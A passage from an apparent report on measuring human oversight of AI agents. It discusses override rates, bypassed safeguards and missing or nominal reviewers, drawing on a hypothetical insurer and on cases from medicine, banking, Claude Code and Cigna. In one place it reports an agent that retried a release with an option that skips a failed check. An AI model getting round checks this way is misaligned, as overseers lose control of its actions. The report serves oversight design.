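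Anthropic acknowledges several other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings push new users towards approving each step. Nearly all the sessions involve software, which people can test before release, whereas checking an insurance claim may take as much expertise as handling it. All the data come from one supplier and cover late 2025 to early 2026. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have supervised it differently from the start.

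The study doesn't measure how many faulty actions users let through, so *s* remains unknown. This matters because Anthropic advises regulators not to require a person to approve every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The data show that experienced users move away from step-by-step approval, but not that the result is as safe. Anthropic also sells the product studied.

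### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have counted overrides for over 20 years. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software can warn of an allergy, an overdose or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can usually override the warning. These systems mostly check orders against a drug database instead of using a language model, but they are a good test of the indicator because researchers have reviewed patients' files to judge whether the doctors were right to override the alerts. In the formula, a wrong output is an alert that was irrelevant to the patient.

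In a 2006 review of 17 papers, van der Sijs and three colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts (reprinted in van der Sijs's doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, 2009). The main exception was a hospital where doctors overrode only 27% of serious overdose warnings, though the same doctors overrode 85% of serious drug interaction warnings. At another hospital, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years.

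Many of these alerts deserved to be overridden. In two of the studies, 36.5% and 39% of alerts were false positives. In another, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override valid alerts, for instance because the drug's benefit outweighed its risk. Patients suffered adverse events after 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts in the three studies that checked. Two of those studies also measured preventable events, which followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other. Van der Sijs and colleagues concluded that only unjustified overrides are a problem, and that a doctor who follows a bad alert can also cause a medication error.

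However, a harmless result doesn't prove that anyone thought about the alert. In one survey, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction warnings without checking them. If most warnings are irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses all of them unread will usually be right.

Later studies had pharmacists or doctors judge each override against written criteria. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that the judges considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and the two numbers have little to do with each other. Four results from the review make this clear:

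| Alerts | Doctors overrode | Judges found appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Dose, intensive care, one study | 93.0% | 88.8% |
| Dose, intensive care, another study | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Kidney function, intensive care | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% |

On a dashboard, the outpatient doctors would look the most attentive of the four groups. Their overrides were the worst.

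Some of this spread probably comes from differences in how the studies judged overrides. Each study wrote its own criteria, and for drug interactions the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Judges within most studies agreed closely, but that shows only that they applied the same criteria consistently. An insurer that has its overrides audited will have the same problem if it changes auditors or criteria from one year to the next.

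The choice of overrides to audit also matters. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study of primary care at practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, covered 24,849 drug interaction alerts, of which doctors accepted 40%. The researchers examined eight overrides from each of the 62 doctors and other prescribers with the highest override rates. They judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate, so even these prescribers usually had a good reason. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp drop in blood pressure or damage to the heart. Because the sample came only from the people who overrode most, this rate may not apply to other prescribers.

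Many systems ask doctors for a reason when they override an alert. According to Poly and colleagues, the most common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A hospital can check whether the monitoring took place. Van der Sijs did this in another chapter of the thesis, by looking up whether patients had an electrocardiogram after a doctor overrode a warning about heart rhythm. Often, however, doctors give no usable reason. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) found that doctors at two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and that 68% of the reasons they typed in freely were nonsensical.

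The rate also varies with the type of case and the doctor's seniority. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 alerts in an emergency department. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Residents, who are still in training, overrode 64%, and senior faculty overrode 56%. A department's rate could therefore rise because of a month with milder cases or a new group of residents.

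A very high override rate can also point to a badly timed alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a new patient's home medication that appeared whenever a doctor opened the form before the pharmacist had finished with it. Doctors had little choice but to dismiss the reminder. The workflow's designers had to fix the problem, as retraining the doctors would not have helped.

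An alert that people often override may still be useful to some of them. For *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs and colleagues asked doctors and pharmacists whether the hospital could safely switch off 24 such alerts. Switching them off for the whole hospital was problematic because doctors differed in what they knew about the drugs and departments differed in how they monitored patients.

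### Credit scores in banks

Many lenders score loan applications and set a cut-off. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, defines a high-side override as refusing an applicant whom the system would accept, and a low-side override as granting credit to someone below the cut-off. A combined override rate would not show whether a bank is turning away good customers or taking on bad ones.

*Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in the credit card lending examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank deposit insurer and supervisor, warns that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score". The chapter's text dates from March 2007. It says that many overrides also make the score hard to evaluate, because the loans on the books no longer reflect decisions based on the score alone. It accepts that the override rate may rise for a while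 when staff don't yet trust a new system. Examiners are supposed to look at the number and type of overrides, whether managers track how they perform, and whether they have affected loan quality.

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) divided overrides by reason. A policy override follows a special rule for certain applications. An informational override is based on facts that the score leaves out, such as a large deposit at the same bank. An intuitive override is based on what the bulletin calls "gut feeling". Managers were supposed to know the volume of each type and measure how the loans turned out.

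Suppose, for example, that a bank makes 200 low-side overrides in a year and 24 of the borrowers (12%) default, compared with 5% of borrowers just above the cut-off. In 100 of these cases the override was informational, meaning the loan officer knew something about the applicant, and four borrowers defaulted, which is close to the 5% rate. In the other 100 it was intuitive, meaning the officer went by instinct, and 20 defaulted, four times the 5% rate. The bank can now stop intuitive overrides and keep informational ones, which it could not have decided from the override rate or the overall default rate alone.

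This works only for low-side overrides. When a loan officer refuses an applicant who scored well, the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The insurer has the same problem. If the second handler cuts a payment from €1,900 to €1,200 and the driver doesn't complain, nobody learns whether €1,900 was correct unless another person re-examines the claim.

Supervisors elsewhere also ask for more than a count of overrides. Bahrain's central bank (CBB) requires banks to identify overrides and track their performance separately. *Input and Output Overrides*, from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), is stricter. It requires banks to limit how often and how far staff override a model, and to recalibrate or replace any model that staff override frequently and materially. But frequent overrides don't necessarily mean that the model is at fault. For example, if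 a model is right 98% of the time, and staff override 20% of its good outputs and 80% of its bad ones, the override rate is 21%, but replacing the model would be the wrong response.

Fixed thresholds have a weak basis in both banking and medicine. BankersOnline, a trade website, relayed hearsay that OCC examiners looked for possible discrimination when a lender overrode more than 10% of scores, but added that the written procedures contained no such rule. The 2006 review of drug alerts mentions a proposed maximum of 40%, which its proposers did not explain.

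The worry about discrimination is still reasonable. BankersOnline gives the example of a loan officer who overrides a refusal for a 37-year-old white man he knows, but might not do the same for a 64-year-old Hispanic woman with the same score. A bank could have a low and stable override rate while granting nearly all its exceptions to one group. To notice this, it has to compare applicants with similar scores, including those who were not given an exception.

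US banks now have less official advice on overrides. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 1997 bulletin in April, and the guidance that the Federal Reserve and the other agencies issued instead does not discuss overriding individual decisions. It does recommend comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes, and doing the same for expert judgement where a model's design relies heavily on it.

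### The immigration detention tool

Sometimes the override rate falls because the organisation has changed the tool to agree with its staff. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whether to detain a person during immigration proceedings. It assessed whether the person was dangerous or likely to abscond, and could recommend detention or release, but officers could override it. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the "release" recommendation in 2017.

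A hypothetical example shows how such a change affects the override rate. Suppose the original tool recommends detention for 70 people out of 100 and release for 30. Officers release two of the 70 and detain 25 of the 30, so they override the tool 27 times and release seven people in total. The agency then alters the tool so that it recommends detention for all 100. If the officers make the same decisions as before, the override rate drops from 27% to 7%, because the 25 people whom the old version recommended releasing but officers detained now count as cases where officer and tool agreed.

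A dashboard would show this as an improvement. To catch it, an organisation has to log the tool's version with every recommendation and treat each version change as a break in the series. It can also run the old version on new cases in the background and count how often the final decision differs from that version's recommendation. In the example, that count would still be 27.

Outcomes would not easily show whether the officers or the tool was right. If officers release somebody, the agency can later see whether that person came to court. A person in detention has no opportunity to abscond, so the records can't show whether the detention was necessary. An agency that judged its tool only by the people it released could therefore identify mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions.

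### What to record with each override

The insurer's review screen should have reviewers choose the reason for an override from a short list, such as a wrong amount, a missed document, new information since the draft, an exception under company policy, or wording. Overrides prompted by new information don't count against the AI, and wording changes have little to do with payments. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, advice from a company that develops credit scores, recommends removing vague codes such as "general" and "miscellaneous". Reviewers in a hurry may still pick the first reason on the list, so someone should check a few of the reasons against the claim files each month.

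The case type should include the kind of claim, the amount and the version of the agent. As with missing reviews, an overall rate can hide a large difference between groups. If handlers override 2% of the drafts on car repairs but 30% of those on injuries, the insurer might decide that the agent shouldn't draft injury decisions.

Data on later outcomes is the most valuable addition and takes the most work to collect. Some of it comes from complaints, appeals and reopened claims, but drivers rarely complain about being overpaid, so the insurer also needs people to recheck a random sample of claims without seeing the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include drafts that the reviewer accepted, because reviewers record reasons only for overrides, and the errors that matter most are in the drafts that nobody overrode.

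This sample can be small and still distinguish the two hypothetical insurers. Each has about 9,500 accepted drafts. If both recheck 200 of them, the insurer with careful reviewers should expect to find about two errors and the other about 54. Planted tests can measure *s* more directly, but the recheck would reveal a difference that is not visible in the override rates, which are 5% at both insurers.

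## Bypasses of a safeguard

A bypass happens when a person or a setting switches off a safeguard or goes round it. It removes the oversight for as long as it lasts, whereas an override may show that oversight works, because somebody looked at the AI's output and disagreed.

Suppose Maria's insurer has built its second check into the claims software, which won't release a payment above €1,000 until another handler has signed. An override by that handler affects one draft, but if somebody turns the block off, every draft goes straight to payment until it is back on. So the insurer can count overrides one by one, but for a bypass it needs to know how long the safeguard was off and how many runs went through during that time.

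Engineers at oil and chemical plants often say "override" when they mean a bypass. *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide from the British regulator HSE for inspectors of offshore installations, uses the word the same way. An insurer that borrows a plant's forms should change the word to "bypass", or it will mix up its counts of bypasses and overrides, which are very different.

### Four hard cases

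A dashboard should count an action as a bypass if the safeguard had no chance to stop it, even if a manager approved the action. It should record the approval in a separate field.

When Maria ticks "always allow" on the permission prompt for the outside database, each later search appears in the log as permitted, which is accurate even though nobody was asked. If the owner of the control had instead decided in advance that searches by claim number need no prompt, the control itself would have changed, and the registry should contain the new version. Maria can't make that change alone, since the prompt is partly there to check her.

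An authorised emergency exception is also a bypass. After a hailstorm, the head of claims might suspend the payment block for five days on drafts of up to €2,000. With hundreds of drivers waiting for money, this may well be the right decision, but it still lets unchecked drafts through. Leaving it out of the count because a senior person approved it would hide the period when the insurer was most exposed.

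A limit raised after a breach is harder to classify. Suppose the agent reaches its daily spending limit and a team leader doubles it. The safeguard is still on, but it now allows spending that it used to block. The old limit may have been too low, but anyone waiting for the agent to restart has a reason to think so. The insurer should therefore treat the increase as a bypass until someone who wasn't held up by the old limit has reviewed it.

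An administrator's exemption is the easiest of the four to miss. If an account is exempt from the payment block, the only event is the granting of the exemption, perhaps years ago. A dashboard that counts this month's bypass events will show zero while that account pays claims unchecked.

### Permission settings in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) has the best figures on how common such settings are. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

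As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also created a permanent rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. For 5%, the rule allowed every shell command. Another 43% had allowed a whole programming language, such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent because a program in that language can do the same things. If both percentages refer to all active users, as they seem to, only about 1.5% had kept to narrow rules. The share of users with any such rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At that pace it would reach 100% within a year, so the growth has to slow.

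The three headline figures measure different things. The 25% is a share of sessions and describes how people were working at the time, while the 62% is a share of people and includes anyone who clicked once and never again. None of the three figures shows how much harm followed, or how many of these users ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command can do less damage.

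A count of refused prompts would miss all of this, because nobody can refuse a prompt that never appears. Suppose the insurer's agent makes 1,000 database searches a month that need permission, and handlers refuse 30 of them. By June, the handlers behind 600 of these searches have ticked "always allow". The other 400 still produce prompts, and handlers refuse 12. If the handlers who ticked "always allow" would have refused at the same rate as before, 18 searches went ahead that they would previously have stopped. Yet the refusal rate is still 3% of prompts, and the drop from 30 refusals to 12 looks like better behaviour by the agent.

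The better indicator is the share of actions needing permission for which a person answered the prompt, which fell from 100% to 40%. The insurer can compute it from the run record, which shows who or what answered each prompt. Sessions with prompts switched off entirely may have no answers to record, so the insurer has to apply its own rule to the list of tool calls to work out where prompts should have appeared. The share also doesn't measure how carefully people answered, and Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see.

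Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the individual and Team plans have run by default in auto mode, in which a classifier, a second AI model, checks risky actions in place of the user. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, but the rule stays in the user's settings file and applies again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A company therefore needs to both scan settings files and log the mode. If it only scans the files, it will count bypasses that aren't in force, and if it only logs the mode, it won't know how many suspended rules could apply again. It should also treat the August change as a break in the time series.

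*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, explains that many users wrote the broad rules for convenience while they were approving actions by hand. If these rules stayed active, the classifier would not see the commands most capable of causing damage. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to drop will never be complete.

The post also describes a bypass attempted by an agent rather than a person. The agent tried to release some software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with an option that skips the check. Auto mode is designed to block such attempts. A record of bypasses therefore needs a field for who initiated each one, with "the agent" as a possible value.

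### Registers of bypassed interlocks

Process plants have had to manage bypasses for decades. An interlock is a device that acts automatically when something goes wrong, for instance by closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Operators sometimes have to disable one to test it, repair it or start the plant. The US offshore rules in eCFR's *General platform operations* allow only temporary bypasses, and only for those purposes. The operator must disable no more devices than necessary, mark each one visibly, and have staff monitor the disabled function until the device is back in service.

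HSE expects an offshore operator to have a strategy that sets out who may authorise a bypass and how long it may last. The strategy should require a more senior signature for safety-critical equipment. Extending a bypass beyond the permitted time requires another assessment and authorisation. The strategy should also cover the combined risk of several bypasses at once, the handover to the next shift, and audits by staff on the installation and onshore. Inspectors treat a bypass of the emergency shutdown system as a concern if it lasts longer than one shift.

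The guide also distinguishes bypasses by where they act. Disabling the valve at the end of the chain is worse than disabling a sensor, because a sensor is only one trigger for a shutdown, while several sensors may rely on the same valve. Similarly, at the insurer, Maria's "always allow" removes one prompt for one handler, whereas turning off the payment block defeats every rule that depends on it, perhaps including a fraud check that nobody had considered.

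All open bypasses go into a register. Chevron, the oil company, requires the register to be in the main control room, where anyone can read it. *Temporary Interlock Bypass* (2018), a best-practice note for plant safety staff, recommends a weekly review because some bypasses stay in effect for a long time.

Each entry also needs a substitute measure, which engineers call a compensating measure. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, requires one whenever a bypass disables or degrades the system, according to the clause quoted in Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?*. The trade site Instrumentation Tools describes another clause, which lets the plant keep running only if a hazards analysis has found the substitute adequate. During the hailstorm, the insurer's substitute might be a supervisor who rechecks one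 payment in ten at the end of each day. That is weaker than a second check on every draft, so somebody should have to write down why it is enough. HSE wants auditors to confirm that people are applying such measures, which a register entry can't show.

The HSE guide doesn't tell operators to count overdue bypasses, but they can do so directly from a register with time limits. This count is probably the first figure an insurer should copy, because it needs no statistics and each overdue bypass has a person's name attached.

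A register contains only what people enter. In 2025 the US offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), inspected five production platforms, each run by a different operator. BSEE (2025) reported that multiple operators had internal policies for tagging and tracking bypasses, but that staff were not adequately documenting them, electronically or on paper. Five platforms picked for a risk-based inspection can't show how common this is across the industry, but they show that an operator can have a written policy and still keep an incomplete register. An earlier alert, BSEE's *Improperly Bypassed Safety Device Poses Work and Environmental Hazards* (2020), describes a high-level sensor disabled with a zip tie, which inspectors found by checking on site.

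Software has an advantage here, because it can add an entry to the register automatically when someone changes a setting. The insurer should still regularly compare the register with the settings in force on each machine and account, to find any bypasses that, like the zip tie, are missing from the register.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 are the best-documented example of people moving a limit after breaching it, though they involved no AI agents. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivative positions so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) from internal emails, risk reports and interviews.

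One of the bank's main limits applied to value-at-risk, an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one day in 20. In January 2012, the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for several days in a row. Risk staff asked for a temporary increase to $140 million, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved it. In their request, they mentioned that the office was preparing a new model that would lower its value-at-risk.

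The new model took effect at the end of January, and the office's value-at-risk halved overnight, from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions kept growing. Their face value rose from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. In May the bank abandoned the new model, which turned out to contain errors, and went back to the old one. This raised the office's average value-at-risk figure for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

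The other measures gave plenty of warning. Between January and April, the office breached its risk limits and advisory thresholds more than 330 times. It exceeded one limit, on losses from small movements in credit spreads, by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in April. When another measure projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, a risk manager dismissed the results as "garbage". The subcommittee found that the bank's systems had reported the breaches to managers as intended, and that managers had mostly ignored them or ended them by raising the limit.

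Strictly speaking, these limits were alarms rather than safeguards in the sense used here, because they didn't block any trades. The breaches set off the alarms as intended, so they weren't bypasses. The bank bypassed the alarms when it raised one limit and changed the model behind it. After the model change, a chart of value-at-risk against its limit would have looked reassuring throughout February.

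This would have been easier to see on a dashboard that listed every limit increase and model change made soon after a breach, with the name of whoever asked for it. As with the immigration detention tool, it would also have helped to plot the old model's figure next to the new one for a few months. For the insurer, that means recording how each breach ended: the agent's spending fell, somebody raised the limit, somebody changed how the software calculates spending, or the breach is still open.

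This case can't show how often raising a limit after a breach is a danger sign. The Senate investigated it because of the loss, and banks presumably raise many limits after a breach without losing billions, so flagging every increase would probably produce many false alarms.

### Indicators from a register of open bypasses

At the end of the month, the insurer's register might look like this.

| What is bypassed | Owner | Reason | Open for | Time limit | Substitute measure | Runs let through |
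|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment block, drafts up to €2,000 | Head of claims | Hailstorm | 3 days | 5 days | Supervisor rechecks one in ten | 260 |
| Permission prompt, outside database | Maria | Too many prompts | 270 days | None | None | 140 |
| Payment block, one administrator's account | Left the company | System migration | 400 days | 30 days | None | 12 |
| Agent's daily spending limit | Team leader | Month-end rush | 9 days | 7 days | Daily cost report | 35 |

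Two of the four bypasses, the administrator's exemption and the spending limit, are overdue. Maria's rule can never become overdue because it has no time limit. An insurer that reports only overdue bypasses rewards people for leaving the time limit blank, so it should also count bypasses without one. Here it would report three of the four.

The dashboard should calculate the age of bypasses from those that are still open. If handlers opened ten bypasses this year, closed nine within a day and forgot the tenth, which has now been open for 300 days, the average duration of the closed ones is less than a day and omits the one that still needs closing.

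The number of runs is only a rough guide to risk. The administrator's account let through only 12 payments, but they might include the largest of the month, and nobody now at the company is responsible for them. That entry should be at the top of the list. The hailstorm exception has the most runs but is the best managed, with an owner, a time limit and a substitute measure.

Repeat bypasses need a separate count, because each one can look harmless. Suppose handlers turn off the payment block 14 times in a month, for four hours each time, always with permission and within the time limit. The overdue count is zero, but the block was off for 56 of the month's 168 working hours, or a third of the time.

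If one handler accounts for most of the 14, the insurer should talk to that person. If nine handlers in four teams did it, the safeguard is probably badly designed. Plant engineers also treat bypasses as a design problem. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, recommends choosing safeguards that operators wouldn't normally need to bypass during start-up. Where a bypass is unavoidable, it suggests a timer that restores the interlock automatically. It also suggests redundant devices, so that staff can repair one without losing the protection.

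The Claude Code figures can be read in this way too, since indiscipline is unlikely to explain why nearly half of the users write themselves a permanent exception. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a filter that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built before auto mode existed. Engineers there hated approving every step, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions altogether. The filter approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. This is a customer story on the supplier's own website and gives no error rate for the filter, but the idea suits the insurer's database prompt. If handlers have refused almost nothing except searches on people unconnected with the claim, the prompt could appear only for those searches, and Maria would have little reason to switch it off.

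## Missing reviewers

The insurer's payment block guarantees a second login on every draft above €1,000, but it doesn't guarantee that the second handler is independent or qualified. Without the block, handlers can pay first and review later or never, so there may be no second login at all.

### Four cases and the fields that reveal them

Suppose that in one month before the insurer built the block, 1,200 drafts needed a second check. After the insurer ruled out lost review records, 45 still failed the test.

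| What went wrong | Drafts | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody assigned a reviewer | 14 | The field for the assigned reviewer is blank |
| The assigned reviewer never acted | 19 | There is an assigned reviewer but no decision before the payment |
| The reviewer approved their own work | 4 | The reviewer also started the run or changed the draft |
| The reviewer lacked the competence | 8 | The staff directory shows no suitable training on the day of the review |

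The first two cases look identical if the review system stores only decisions, because in both a payment has no recorded decision. To tell them apart, the insurer has to log the assignment as a separate event, and preferably the opening of the draft as well. If reviewers opened three of the 19 drafts and closed them without deciding, they may have had doubts they never wrote down, so the insurer should recheck those three payments first.

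Comparing the requester's login with the approver's catches Maria if she approves a draft she requested, but not if she uses a second account or has rewritten a draft that a colleague requested. The comparison should include everyone who worked on the draft. Bodkin and colleagues set a stricter rule for their proposed audits of human understanding, in which auditors must step aside if they had a meaningful role in the work or supervised it. Under that rule, a team leader who told Maria how to settle the claim can't be the second reader.

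Bodkin and colleagues hold whoever directed the work and accepted the result accountable for all of it, however much the AI did. On that view, Maria's reading of the agent's draft is part of producing it and doesn't count as the second check, which someone else still has to do.

Competence is the hardest to establish because the run record has no information on it. It also depends on the case, since a handler who knows car repairs may be unable to judge an injury claim. In California health insurance, only a licensed doctor or health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may refuse to authorise treatment as medically unnecessary, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A dashboard can check the licence, but somebody has to decide in advance which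 specialities match which treatments.

Training records also go out of date. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who rely on automation for long periods lose some of the skills they need to oversee it. The paper adds that experts tend to trust AI too much on tasks slightly outside their own field. A handler who passed a course on repair costs three years ago, and has mostly approved the agent's figures since, would still count as qualified on the dashboard.

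### Separation of duties

The rule against approving one's own work is an example of what auditors call separation of duties, which is meant to stop people from hiding their own errors or fraud. Auditors usually distinguish four duties in a transaction: approving it, recording it, handling the money and reconciling the accounts. They then look for anyone who holds two of them.

They do this by reading the access rights to see who could have requested and approved the same payment, and the transactions to see who did. At the insurer, six accounts might have both rights, while only one handler used them, on the four drafts in the table. A dashboard built only on run records would show the four drafts but not the other five accounts, which would remain a weakness even in a month with no self-approvals.

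The agent's access rights matter too. If it can both draft a payment and enter an approval in the claims software, one program holds two duties. If it works under Maria's login, the insurer can't tell whether she or the agent entered an approval.

Two people can also defeat the separation by approving each other's drafts unread. The insurer can count how often each pair of handlers review each other's work, but in a team of three the same pairs will recur often for innocent reasons, so a small team may need a reviewer from another office.

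Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the value of an outside reader in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They had an AI model read the full logs of 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it, though a person reading the log might have. But the second handler at the insurer would need access to the run, since such evidence may never reach the finished draft. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often a reader would raise a false alarm over a successful run.

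### When the reviewer is on record

None of the four cases includes a nominal review. In such a review, every field in the record is correct, so the remaining evidence is indirect, such as how long the review took.

Bodkin and colleagues give an invented but plausible example. A team has built software that automatically picks the best version of an AI model from a series of test runs. A colleague has reviewed every code change at normal speed. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that breaks off early, the team leader says the software leaves it out. The software actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could win, and nobody present knows whether one ever has.

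### Code review in open-source AI projects

The same paper uses real data to show that the presence of a reviewer and the reviewer's visible effort can diverge. Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. Contributors to such projects submit changes to the code, which other people can review before someone merges them. The paper compares the first quarter of 2024, before the AI coding agents the study could detect were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026. Contributors merged between 54,000 and 162,000 changes per quarter.

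A change counted as reviewed if someone other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks. Reviews by bots did not count. The results for June 2026 are below.

| Changes | Merged | Reviewed by another person | Comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 33,535 | 78.8% | 1.82 |
| AI use detected | 9,697 | 71.2% | 1.44 |
| Very high-volume accounts | 7,781 | 19.8% | 0.80 |

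For changes without detected AI use, the review rate stayed at roughly 80%. The rate for AI changes was lower in every month, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But these rates pool all changes, so a project that merges thousands counts for far more than one that merges 50. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of core contributors instead, the gap disappeared. In June, the weighted rates were 78.1% with AI and 78.2% without. A few busy projects probably merge many AI changes and review relatively little, while reviewers elsewhere don't skip a change because AI wrote it. An insurer that finds fewer reviews for AI drafts should compare the rates within each team before blaming the handlers' attitude to AI.

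The third group consists of 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in any one quarter. In early 2024, other people reviewed about half of their changes. By spring 2026, that share had fallen below 30%. In repositories active in every quarter, it fell less, to a quarterly median of 40%, so part of the drop reflects which projects were in the sample. Bodkin and colleagues defined this group by volume alone and did not check whether the accounts used AI.

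These accounts merged 15% of all changes in June but 39% of those that nobody else had reviewed. Across the three groups, the share of changes with a reviewer fell from about 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026, even though the rate for the largest group barely moved. A dashboard that leaves out automated accounts as atypical would not show most of that decline.

Reviewers also commented less. On reviewed changes without detected AI use, comments per thousand lines fell from about 4 in early 2024 to 1.8 in June 2026. On changes with detected AI use, the rate ended at 36% of the early 2024 level. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reviewers are paying less attention.

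Their monthly figures show that, between March 2024 and June 2026, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew by about 60%, from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.4 to 1.1. Most of the fall in comments per line therefore comes from the larger changes. That may still be a problem, since more lines need more reading, but the line counts include program-generated files that nobody would normally read. The comment counts also leave out comments made in meetings or in review summaries.

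The study can't fully separate AI work from other work. It detects AI use from notes that tools attach to the code, the accounts of known coding agents and the names of branches (working copies of the code). It misses suggestions that a programmer accepts inside an editor, tools that leave no mark, and AI use in projects where merging erases the notes. The group without detected AI use therefore contains an unknown amount of AI-written code, which would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

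The unreviewed 20% of changes are not necessarily cases of missing reviewers either. The study did not establish which changes required a review under each project's own rules, and a project may allow an experienced contributor to correct a spelling mistake without review. An organisation with a registry can identify missing reviewers more reliably because it knows which reviews were due.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

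The best-known figures on review time come from Cigna, a US health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and picks out combinations that Cigna's rules don't cover. A doctor who works for Cigna then signs the refusals. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica later wrote that the 1.2-second average came from spreadsheets tracking how fast the doctors worked.

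Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed refusals in batches without opening patient files, and one said that 50 took about ten seconds. The average time per claim therefore doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any particular one. Every refusal had a doctor's electronic signature, so a count of missing reviewers would have been zero.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. On its fact page, Cigna describes PxDx as simple matching of codes, without AI or algorithms, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, that patients have already been treated by then, and that their doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit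 brought by patients, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing, and that written policies made this efficient.

The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's argument that its claims software met this promise because doctors used it. In the judge's view, the plain language of the plans did not allow an algorithm to make the decision, even if a medical director "pushes the button". The judge also doubted that anyone could oversee the software at 1.2 seconds per claim.

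The court assumed the patients' allegations were true, as is normal at that stage, and dismissed some of their other claims. It did not determine how long the doctors spent. In August 2026, the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a timetable under which they would still be arguing in 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

Complaints would have been a poor guide to the quality of these reviews. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. One patient who did appeal was a doctor billed $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal to pay, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

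### Review time and reviewer load

Review time is the interval between opening a draft and deciding on it, and its average is easy to misread. If a handler approves 90 drafts after five seconds each and another ten after leaving each open for half an hour over lunch, the average is just over three minutes, which looks reasonable, but the median is five seconds. A more useful indicator is the share of reviews that took less time than the work could need.

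The insurer can find that minimum by timing a few careful handlers on real claims. If the quickest of them needs 40 seconds to open the photographs and the garage's quote, an approval after ten seconds is worth asking about. The handler may have a good reason, such as having already read the draft at Maria's desk. A long review time is much weaker evidence that someone checked the claim, because the screen can stay open while nobody is looking at it. Logging whether the reviewer opened the photographs is easy and harder to misinterpret, though it still can't show that anyone looked at them properly.

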